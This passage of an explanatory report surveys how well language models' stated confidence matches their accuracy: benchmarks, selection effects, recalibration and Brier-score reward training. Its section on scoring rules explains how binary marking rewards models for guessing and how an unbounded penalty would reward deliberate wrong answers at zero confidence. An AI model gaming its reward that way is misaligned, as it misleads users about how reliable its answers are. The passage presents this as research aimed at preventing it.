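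Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than the random guesser. This doesn't necessarily mean their confidence was uninformative, because the Brier score also depends on the base rate. A guesser who is right a quarter of the time and always states 25% confidence scores fairly well because its results are fairly predictable. Claude Opus 4.1 scored slightly worse than the guesser but better than it would have by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence, so its confidence carried some information. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored no better than it would have by always stating its overall accuracy.

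Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly calibrated. Nearly all its ratings were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little to do with whether the answer was right. The older Gemini 2.5 models did better, so newer models are not always better calibrated. Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, but the standard and high scores are too close to tell apart given the spread between runs.

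The best models erred by being underconfident, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so on all four kinds of question. On the unknowable questions, it and other strong models tended to give 25% as their confidence but were right considerably more often than that, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael and colleagues found overconfidence instead, in a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. The gap varied widely between sets. Most models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right on average, and underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

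Logic puzzles differ from science questions in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability. For a man who has reached 80, almost any sensible guess will be within 20 years, but no guess is likely to be within one.

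The models stated an average confidence of 34.2% with the one-year margin, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% with the 20-year margin, where the true figure was 92.0%. These averages combine models that reason at length before answering with ordinary chat models, and the two groups differed greatly.

| LifeEval | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
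| Mean true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Growth of overconfidence with difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Ratings that are multiples of 5% | 61% | 91% |

The figure for growth is 0 if stated confidence falls exactly as fast as the chance of success, and 1 if it doesn't respond to difficulty at all. Claude Haiku 3, the oldest of the Claude models, scored 0.996 and stated about 80% confidence on average. The reasoning models came much closer to 0, but they are also mostly newer and larger, so the table does not show that reasoning made the difference. Comparing GPT-5 at three levels of effort better isolates the effect of reasoning, and the gain there was modest.

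A hard-easy effect can occur without a general tendency to overclaim. If a model gives 65% confidence whatever the margin, its confidence will be far too high with a one-year margin and too low with a 20-year one, because its accuracy changes with the margin and its confidence doesn't. Any noise in stated confidence produces a milder version of the same effect.

The researchers preregistered a plan to score each guess as right or wrong but used the true probability instead. This seems to be an improvement, because it removes luck from the scores. The models may have seen the life tables in training, which would have helped their guesses but would make the chat models' poor calibration harder to excuse.

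Newer models show the part of the effect that concerns easy questions. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, quizzed six models on reading values from pictures of charts and tables. The results date from August and September 2026.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 96.1% |
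| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Grok-4.6 | 88.7% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |

In this table, GPT-5.6-sol is the best calibrated of the six models, and Claude Fable 5 is underconfident. The order reversed on a harder test, in which Sánchez had models search a folder of financial documents for the facts needed to answer a question. GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Its accuracy was 15 points lower than in the table, while its stated confidence hardly changed. Fable 5's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy. Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, warns that several of the study's conclusions depend on the program that graded the document answers.

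### Questions that models had already failed

The largest calibration errors come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Contributors submitted over 70,000 questions, and human reviewers saw only the 13,000 or so that several leading models had answered incorrectly. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard updated to September 2026, lists a calibration error for 53 entries. The organisers square the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of answers, average the squares and take the square root. This gives large gaps more weight than the usual expected calibration error does. The table sorts the entries by accuracy.

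| Accuracy on the exam | Entries | Calibration error, range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30% | 11 | 20–57 | 47 |
| 10% to 30% | 20 | 34–82 | 62 |
| Under 10% | 22 | 69–89 | 81 |

The top entry on the leaderboard answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39 points. The newest entry, Sonnet 5.5, answered 46.1% correctly, but the leaderboard lists no calibration error for it. Calibration has improved as accuracy has risen, yet only five of the 53 entries have an error below 40 points.

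These figures are hard to reconcile with ConfidenceBench, where Claude Opus 4.6 was cautious on every kind of question and had an expected calibration error of only 7 points. Some of the difference comes from computing the error in two different ways, but most of it probably comes from how the organisers chose the questions, since even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on questions chosen because it failed them.

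Suppose a model states 90% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. An examiner then makes a new test from the 100 questions it got wrong. On this test, the model still states 90% confidence but gets every question wrong. Now suppose a second model has the same confidence and accuracy on the original 1,000 questions but shares only half of the first model's errors. It gets 50 of the 100 questions right and looks overconfident by 40 points. This apparent overconfidence comes from the choice of questions, not from a tendency in either model to overstate its confidence. The examiner raised the error rate from 10% to 100% for the first model and to 50% for the second, which changed what a stated 90% means, just as the meaning of the red light in the chemical plant changed when faults became rare.

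But selection can't be the whole explanation. The second- and third-place entries have almost the same accuracy on the same questions, 46.5% and 46.4%, yet one has a calibration error of 20 points and the other 51. The one with the lower error must have been much better at detecting when it was likely to be wrong. Questions for specialists usually look difficult, and a model could use that as a cue to state lower confidence.

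Some of the error may also come from the answer key, because a confident correct answer counts as a confident mistake if the key is wrong. In early 2025 the organisers removed questions that outsiders had shown to be faulty, and they have since continued to correct a second version of the exam.

Asking a model routine questions is more like the chart quiz, where most models were right more often than their stated confidence implied. A specialist who asks only the questions that colleagues could not answer is doing much the same as the examiner, and should expect answers given with 90% confidence to be right far less often.

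In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. All were to come from geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved spaces. The model gave a probability for each conjecture on 12 August 2026 and had tried them all by 1 September. The researchers excluded 13 that turned out to be already solved or not clearly and faithfully stated.

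| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

The model solved nine of the 87 remaining problems, or 10%, with proofs or counterexamples that a computer checked, but its stated confidence had averaged 62%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% each time or the 0.093 by stating 10%. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model often mistook a plausible first step for a full proof. The problem it had given 90% reduced to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

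Here too, selection made the model look worse. It picked the problems where its own estimates were high, and such a list will contain more overestimates than underestimates even if the errors cancel out across all problems. Its estimates for the problems it passed over are unknown. Selection probably explains some of the 51-point gap, but it can hardly explain all of it.

The probabilities were still somewhat useful for choosing which problems to work on. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, but with only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.52 to 0.91 by a standard approximation. The true uncertainty is larger because some of the problems were variants of one another. The model used one argument to solve two of the nine and another to solve three.

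### A few favourite numbers

Accuracy and calibration error are averages, so they don't show how few different confidence values a model uses. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions.

| Model | Most common rating | Share of answers | Share with the top three ratings | Different ratings used |
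|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 21 |
| Qwen3 235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 17 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence in two-thirds of its answers, and 79% of those were correct. GPT-5.2 was correct on 85% of the answers for which it stated 95% confidence. Stated confidence can be even less accurate in small models, as Cacioli's study of Gemma 3 4B showed.

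This clustering limits how a display could use the ratings. If two thirds of the answers have the same rating, no threshold can divide them, and about a fifth of them will be wrong without any warning. The remaining ratings still separate right from wrong answers to some extent. AUROC ranged from 0.74 for Qwen3 30B to 0.88 for GPT-5.2, similar to the mediocre alarms in the experiments on operators.

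Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the two best Brier scores on ConfidenceBench, so its tendency to report 100 may depend on the setting. A quarter of the ConfidenceBench questions were unknowable. Its prompt also defined 25, 50 and 100, whereas Dai and Wang defined only the two ends of the scale.

They also varied the scale itself. Their main measure is in effect the d′ of stated confidence as a detector of right answers, where "high confidence" means a rating above 90% or 95% of the way up the scale. Averaged over the six models and a smaller seventh, it was:

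| Scale offered | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean d′ of the ratings | 1.34 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.49 | 1.51 |

All seven models did best with the scale from 0 to 20, and Dai and Wang recommend it as an alternative to the usual 0 to 100. The advantage held for GPT-5.2 at three temperatures and with three prompt wordings. But it is small, and some of it may come from the measure. On a scale from 0 to 5, only a 5 lies above the 90% cutoff, so a rating of 4 never counts as high confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, every rating from 91 up counts. The cutoffs fall in different places on each scale, and a model's most frequent ratings may happen to fall on the better side of some of them.

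The experiments with odd scales give clearer evidence that models don't use the scale as the prompt defines it. When the prompt defined 60 as no confidence and 100 as certainty, all six models bunched their ratings near the top instead of spreading them over the 40 points available. Their ratings also separated right from wrong answers less well, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's d′ falling from 1.42 to 1.12. With a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of the ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range, and most were still multiples of five.

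Moving the top of the scale from 100 to 97 lowered d′ slightly in every model, though a person who understood the request would hardly notice the change in scale. This fits the view that models partly imitate how people use round numbers.

### Rewording the request and asking again

A good measure of confidence shouldn't depend much on how the request is worded. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that stated confidence was fairly robust, with an average robustness score of 0.913 when the confidence request was reworded and 0.986 when the request for an answer was reworded. Using synonyms or a new scale made less difference than using phrases that express degrees of confidence. Models with up to 32 billion parameters had the most trouble, especially when they had to choose from a list of such phrases.

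Small average changes in confidence can still matter for a graded display, because they can move an answer across a threshold. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that equivalent prompts moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. If green meant a confidence of 0.8 or more, those answers would change colour because of wording alone. Zhang and colleagues found that the text before the question can have a similar effect.

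The difference between words and numbers is a larger problem. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of eliciting confidence from models of about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the first, the model gave a number from 0 to 100. In the second, it chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". In the third, the prompt didn't mention confidence, and the model could answer or pass, scoring one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass.

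Under those rules, answering is better than passing only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. A model that rates its answer at 90 should therefore answer, and one that calls its answer mostly a guess should pass. If stated confidence reflected one stable quantity, the three formats would rank the answers in a similar order, and the researchers set a correlation of 0.60 as the minimum. They concluded that stated confidence depends on the format and does not reflect one stable quantity. The pass option is a demanding test because a small model may fail to work out when passing is better, but that would not explain a disagreement between labels and numbers.

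Hedges that a model writes unprompted are even harder to compare with numbers. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 54 responses, a tiny share of the total, contained a phrase such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure" instead of a usable answer. The researchers called these responses promising for people who use the models, but excluded them because they hadn't planned a way to score them. Most calibration figures describe numbers that researchers asked for, although ordinary users mostly see prose without numbers.

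A model's stated confidence can also change when the same prompt is run again. On ConfidenceBench, the standard deviation of the Brier score over three runs was 0.006 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.012 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each score is an average over 200 questions, so changes on single questions largely cancel out. If the questions vary independently, the squared error on a typical question must vary by about 0.08 from run to run for Claude and 0.17 for Gemini. For comparison, a right answer's squared error rises by 0.15 when the stated confidence drops from 90% to 60%. These results suggest that a model's confidence in a particular answer can vary between runs even when its overall score is steady, though three runs give only a rough estimate and some of the variation comes from changed answers rather than changed confidence.

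An ordinary user can't easily tell the two kinds of change apart, because a chatbot usually answers in the same assured tone whatever the answer is. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, looked at this in everyday use. Full Fact's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the replies to 22 of the questions by hand. The subjects included the rules on voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

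Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But chatbots sometimes gave old rules or figures as if they were current, and several described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases the answers were inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. Full Fact could see the inconsistency because its staff asked every day. Someone who asks about voter identification the evening before an election sees only one answer, which may not show that the chatbot gives others.

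## Correcting and training stated confidence

Stated confidence is often wrong in a predictable direction. Someone who knows how often a model is right when it states 95% can correct the number without changing the model. A developer can also train the model by rewarding it for accurate confidence. Both methods need answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

### Relabelling from past answers

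Suppose that a model has answered 200 questions, a person has marked the answers, and the model used only three different ratings.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 120 | 84 | 70% |
| 90% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 80% | 30 | 12 | 40% |

The simplest recalibration replaces each stated confidence with the observed share of correct answers in this table, so a new answer stated at 95% is relabelled 70%. On these 200 answers, relabelling lowers the calibration error from 0.285 to zero and the Brier score from 0.306 to 0.222. Results on new answers will be somewhat worse because the observed shares are estimates. With 12 right out of 30, for example, the true share could easily be anywhere from 25% to 58%.

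A table gets noisier as the number of ratings grows, so researchers usually fit a rule instead. Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting labels that never fall as stated confidence rises, and gives neighbouring ratings the same label where their observed shares are out of order. Temperature scaling has a single adjustable number, T:

log odds of new label = (log odds of stated confidence) / T

A T of about 3.5 turns 95% into 70%. It also turns 80% into 60%, although those answers were right only 40% of the time. No other temperature would fix this, because dividing by T cannot move a probability from above 50% to below it. Platt scaling adds a second adjustable number that removes the restriction:

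log odds of new label = a × (log odds of stated confidence) + b

With a = 0.80 and b = −1.52, the three ratings become 70%, 56% and 40%.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) compared these methods on 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered school science questions and questions from TruthfulQA, where the wrong options are common misconceptions. Shen fitted each map on 200 marked questions. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set, the model was usually wrong but stated high confidence, and temperature scaling could lower the calibration error only to near its theoretical limit. Gemma 3 1B, for example, was right on about a quarter of the science questions and had a calibration error of 0.687. Temperature scaling lowered the error to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030.

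A correction as simple as Platt scaling is hard to beat on calibration error alone. Zhao and colleagues compared it with steering, their method of weakening the internal components that inflate confidence, and Platt scaling gave the lower error in all four comparisons. For Llama 3.2 3B on factual questions, the error was 0.008 with Platt scaling and 0.020 with steering.

But relabelling with an increasing map does not improve discrimination, because AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, which the map leaves unchanged. In the example above, AUROC is 0.61 with either set of labels. If a model states 95% for every answer and is right 70% of the time, recalibration turns every 95% into 70%, which makes the model the same as the forecaster Flat. Gemma 3 1B came close to this. On the science questions, its confidence after Platt scaling was nearly accurate on average, but its AUROC was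 0.516, so the confidence was almost useless for finding the errors.

Isotonic regression can even lose information, because it merges ratings. In Shen's experiments it reduced an average of 20 different ratings to about five.

### Using a correction on new questions

The 70% label in the example applies to one model answering one kind of question. When Shen used a single temperature for every model and both question sets, the average calibration error was 0.157. Using a separate temperature for each question set reduced the error only to 0.155, but using one for each combination of model and question set reduced it to 0.072. Shen also took the confidence thresholds that kept the error rate within 20% on the science questions and applied them to TruthfulQA, where all five models tested exceeded 20% by 1 to 31 percentage points.

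Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested such transfers on a larger scale. They had eight small language models judge another model's answers and state the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from eight fields, including arithmetic, computer code and reading comprehension. The researchers fitted a correction in one field, applied it in another and checked whether the Brier score was worse than with no correction.

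| Method | Fitted in another field | Fitted on 16 marked answers from the new field |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | worse in 34% of cases | worse in 12% |
| Temperature scaling | worse in 13% | worse in 9% |

Most of the harm came from applying the more flexible map to a new field. Each of those maps was fitted to only 24 answers, so small samples may explain some of the harm. Still, Platt scaling worked better when fitted to 16 answers from the target field than to 24 from another field. Transfer was riskier with four stronger judges, whose confidence needed less correction. For them, a Platt map from another field did harm in 55% of cases.

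Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee a good correction for a new field without marked answers from it, unless it assumes something about how the fields are related. For example, the questions and the stated confidence could look identical in two fields, while the model is right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Without marked answers, any method must give the same label in both fields, and that label will be at least 25 points off in at least one of them.

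### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Recalibration does not change the model. To improve discrimination, a developer has to change how the model arrives at its confidence, and the usual way of rewarding models makes this harder.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Guessing is the best policy under ordinary marking, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, which is above 0 even when p is 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that expresses uncertainty will score below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Most tests of language models use this kind of marking, so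 tuning models to do well on them encourages guessing.

In a talk about the paper, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Santosh Vempala proposes subtracting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess is worth p − k(1 − p), which is positive only when

p > k / (1 + k)

If the penalty k is 3, answering is worthwhile above 75% confidence, and if k is 9, the threshold rises to 90%. An operator deciding whether to act on an alarm follows the same rule, with k as the loss from a needless action and the forgone point as the loss from a miss.

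### A reward for accurate confidence

A penalty for wrong answers teaches a model when to keep quiet. Teaching it to state how sure it is requires a reward that depends on the stated number, and the Brier score supplies one. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the squared term is zero only when q = p. The model therefore does best by stating the true probability. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.2725 for stating 95% and 0.21 for stating 70%. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

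The Brier penalty is dangerous on its own. At q = p it equals p(1 − p), which is zero when the answer is certain to be right but also when it is certain to be wrong. A model could avoid the penalty altogether by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding one point for a right answer. The expected reward becomes

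p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

This is highest when the model picks the answer most likely to be right and states its actual chance.

The logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule common in machine learning, does not work here because its penalty has no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0. The model would therefore get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

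### What the rewards achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each needing facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The model reasoned in writing, answered, analysed its uncertainty and then stated a confidence. The table compares the results on HotpotQA with the average over six other question sets.

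| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA → other sets | AUROC, HotpotQA → other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40% | 0.53 → 0.40 | 0.54 → 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63% | 0.37 → 0.46 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| The same, plus a second model trained to rate the answers | 63% | 0.07 → 0.24 | 0.66 → 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62% | 0.03 → 0.21 | 0.69 → 0.68 |

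The figures in the second row match those of a model that always states 100%. Recalibration could have brought that model's calibration error on HotpotQA close to zero by relabelling 100% as 63%, but its AUROC would have stayed at 0.50. The rise in AUROC to 0.69 is therefore the more impressive result of the Brier penalty. It is still modest, below the 0.77 of the weaker quality-control alarm described earlier, and part of the rise may come from detecting that a paragraph was missing.

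The reward mattered more than the written analysis of uncertainty. Asking for the analysis without the Brier penalty reduced the calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. With the penalty but no analysis, the error was 0.09. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the separate rating model matched the Brier penalty on calibration and had a better AUROC (0.78 compared with 0.67). However, it required training and running two models.

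In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply the Brier score more directly. Their method reads the probability the model gives to each possible rating from 0 to 100, calculates the Brier penalty for each rating, and trains the model to reduce the average penalty. It needs only 2,000 marked answers and took four minutes on four graphics processors. They also trained on HotpotQA. In the next table, the figures for the other datasets are averages calculated from the published results on four datasets.

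| Model | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.79 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

Training on one set of questions clearly helped on others, whereas a recalibration map fitted on one set often fails on another. After training on percentages, the models were also better at rating their answers "high", "medium" or "low". But the calibration error outside HotpotQA remained large in both studies, at 0.13 to 0.25. Damani and colleagues found that when their model gave several conflicting answers to one unfamiliar question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains a model to state its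 confidence both before and after reasoning, also improved calibration on unfamiliar questions, but it too reports that calibration on them "remains challenging".

### Ratings that the model hardly ever tries

Models that already reason at length are harder to train in this way. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three such models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of the responses were wrong. Reward training samples several responses from the model and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely, so it cannot reinforce a stated confidence of 30% that the model never produces, even when 30% would have received a higher reward.

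They show that the average push towards a rating equals

(probability of stating it) × (its expected reward − the average reward)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model chooses between stating 95% and 30%. Training pushes the model towards 30% about 25 times as strongly if it already states 30% half of the time as if it does so once in a hundred times. The same formula applies to ConfTuner, because it weights each rating's penalty by the rating's probability. This might be why Qwen2.5 7B improved so little on HotpotQA.

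When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues, its calibration error fell during training but its AUROC did not rise. The model mostly switched between a few ratings that it used often. After training, its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 10% lower. In their final comparison, over eight mathematics tests, however, AUROC was 0.82 with this reward and 0.72 without any training.

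To remedy this, they broaden the range of ratings before the reward training starts. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 40% of the responses to a question are right, the right ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses for each target. It learns the ratings from all the responses but the reasoning only from the right ones, so it doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes.

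This preparation lowered the calibration error after reward training from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight sets of general questions. It raised AUROC to 0.86 on mathematics and 0.71 on the general questions. The preparation also helped with four other kinds of reward. On the general questions, however, even the improved confidence was only slightly more informative than a constant. The model's Brier score was 0.232, and it would have scored 0.248 by stating its overall accuracy of 46% every time.

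### Training a model on its own success rate

Cacioli encountered a similar shortage of low ratings while trying to improve the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Cacioli then trained it to give its most common answer with a confidence that rose from 5% if none of the ten answers were right to 95% if all were. The preregistered plan was to train only on questions where the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model errors.

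This failed. AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by almost eight points. The filter had removed nearly all the questions with low targets, so the model trained almost entirely on targets of 95% and learned to state that number.

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained again on all 2,000 questions, which was not in the original plan. AUROC rose to 0.774. A control version, trained on the same confidence targets in shuffled order, stayed at 0.501, so the improvement did not come from practising the format alone. But the trained model rated almost every answer either 5% or 95%. About 22% of the answers it rated 5% were right, as were 77% of those it rated 95%, so relabelling the ratings as 22% and 77% would give a usable two-stage display. Accuracy was more than seven points lower than before training, perhaps because the model had also learned to repeat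 its own wrong answers. On MMLU, which was not part of the training, AUROC reached only 0.616.

The method needs an answer key to count the correct samples, so Cacioli's description of it as teaching the model its own consistency, without an outside judge of correctness, isn't quite right. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its sample agreement is 100%, but its target under this method is 5%. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can learn to recognise its consistent errors from marked examples, and on new trivia questions it partly could.

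### Confident errors on unfamiliar questions

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined how far such learning generalizes. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics were different from the training topics. The prediction came from a linear probe trained together with the model, not from a number the model wrote.

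Before training, the confidence the models stated had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. On the medical questions, however, the predictions followed something other than accuracy. For Qwen3.5 9B, their correlation with accuracy was 0.81, but their correlation with the model's consistency was 0.94. Consistency here means how far the model's probability is concentrated on one option, whichever option that is:

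consistency = 1 − (entropy of the option probabilities / highest possible entropy)

Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, including the right one. Its accuracy on the question is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88. A prediction that tracks consistency will be high, so the model will appear to know the answer. This happened on many of the medical questions. The predictions never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, even where the model had given the right option almost no probability.

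In arithmetic, by contrast, models that had trained on other sums predicted their accuracy at multiplying by a one-digit number almost perfectly, even on questions they consistently got wrong. On science or medicine questions, the same models' predictions again followed the consistency of their answers. Across all the test questions, the predictions followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training questions.

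Yax and colleagues suggest that the models first learn, quickly, to judge how settled their own answer is, which works on any subject. In their account, the models later learn from the marks which kinds of question they get wrong, as an outside observer might, and this knowledge applies mainly to questions like those in training. This fits the results, but the models were fairly small and answered without reasoning. Only the arithmetic test had new topics close enough to the training topics to show the second kind of learning across a whole question set.

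This also explains why the hardest errors survive training. A model that has learned a common falsehood can be as confident in it as in a fact, so its confidence doesn't distinguish the two. In a field where people have marked many answers, training can teach a model where it tends to be confidently wrong, and recalibration can correct any remaining general overconfidence. In an unfamiliar field, high confidence after training mostly indicates that the model would give the same answer again. Finding confident errors there requires outside evidence, such as newly marked answers or a second model that doesn't share the first one's mistakes.

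## Putting a graded display on generated text

Colouring a language model's claims green, amber and red requires the same conditions as a likelihood alarm: a defined event, a fixed detector, a stable base rate, checkable outcomes and a known error rate when no alert appears. Generated text meets some of these conditions much more easily than others.

### Testing text against the conditions for an alarm

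The obvious event to warn about is a false claim, but people can disagree about which claims are false. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, sorted the claims in GPT-4's answers into factual, subjective, unverifiable and false, and accepted the factual and subjective ones. Under that rule, "a respected journalist" passes, but a true birth date that nobody can find online fails. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. A narrower event, such as a sentence that the attached document does not support, leaves less room for disagreement.

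A provider can change how a model runs without changing the model, which makes it hard to keep the detector fixed. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured the effect with eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. For each question they kept every option whose probability passed a cut-off, which they had set so that the kept options would include the right answer 90% of the time. The kept options included the right answer 90.2% of the time when they set and used the cut-off under the same settings, but 63.9% of the time on average when they set it under a different temperature or numerical precision.

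For example, suppose a model gives four options 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the cut-off is 15%, so the third option stays in. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The third option falls to 13% and drops out, although the ranking is unchanged. The size of the effect varied between models and tests, and some combinations became too cautious, so no single correction would work everywhere. Doula and Mühlhäuser describe a safe alternative of finding the cut-off for every setting and using the most cautious one, but this keeps more wrong options.

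Keeping the settings fixed may not be enough either. Vandeventer and colleagues point out that a model's output can depend on hardware, batching and numerical libraries even at a temperature of zero.

The base rate of correct claims depends on what people ask. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, only about a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of errors, compared with about three quarters of its answers to search queries and mathematics problems. Suppose that 80% of a model's claims are right overall, and 95% of those marked green are right. If users turn to a subject where only half of the claims are right, and the scores separate right from wrong as well as before, the accuracy of green claims falls to 83%, although the colours look the same to users.

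Whether anyone can check the outcome depends on the claim. A reader can look up a date of birth in a minute but may never find out whether a minister was bluffing.

Unlike the plant's green light, an unmarked sentence has no known error rate until somebody measures that rate. The lack of a mark could mean that a program checked the sentence and found nothing wrong, or that it never checked. A display can mark only what the model wrote, so if a summary leaves out the one report that contradicts it, there is no sentence to colour for the omission.

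### From a paragraph to coloured claims

A feasible design first splits the text into claims, since one paragraph can contain both accurate and invented ones. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a small language model rewrites an answer as separate claims of at most 15 words, with names in place of pronouns. A second program checks each claim using another language model, a document collection or a web search, and turns the result into a score between 0 and 1.

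The score can also come from agreement between samples. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write five more answers to each question and counted how many repeated each claim. They also asked GPT-4 for its confidence in each claim, but the counts looked more promising.

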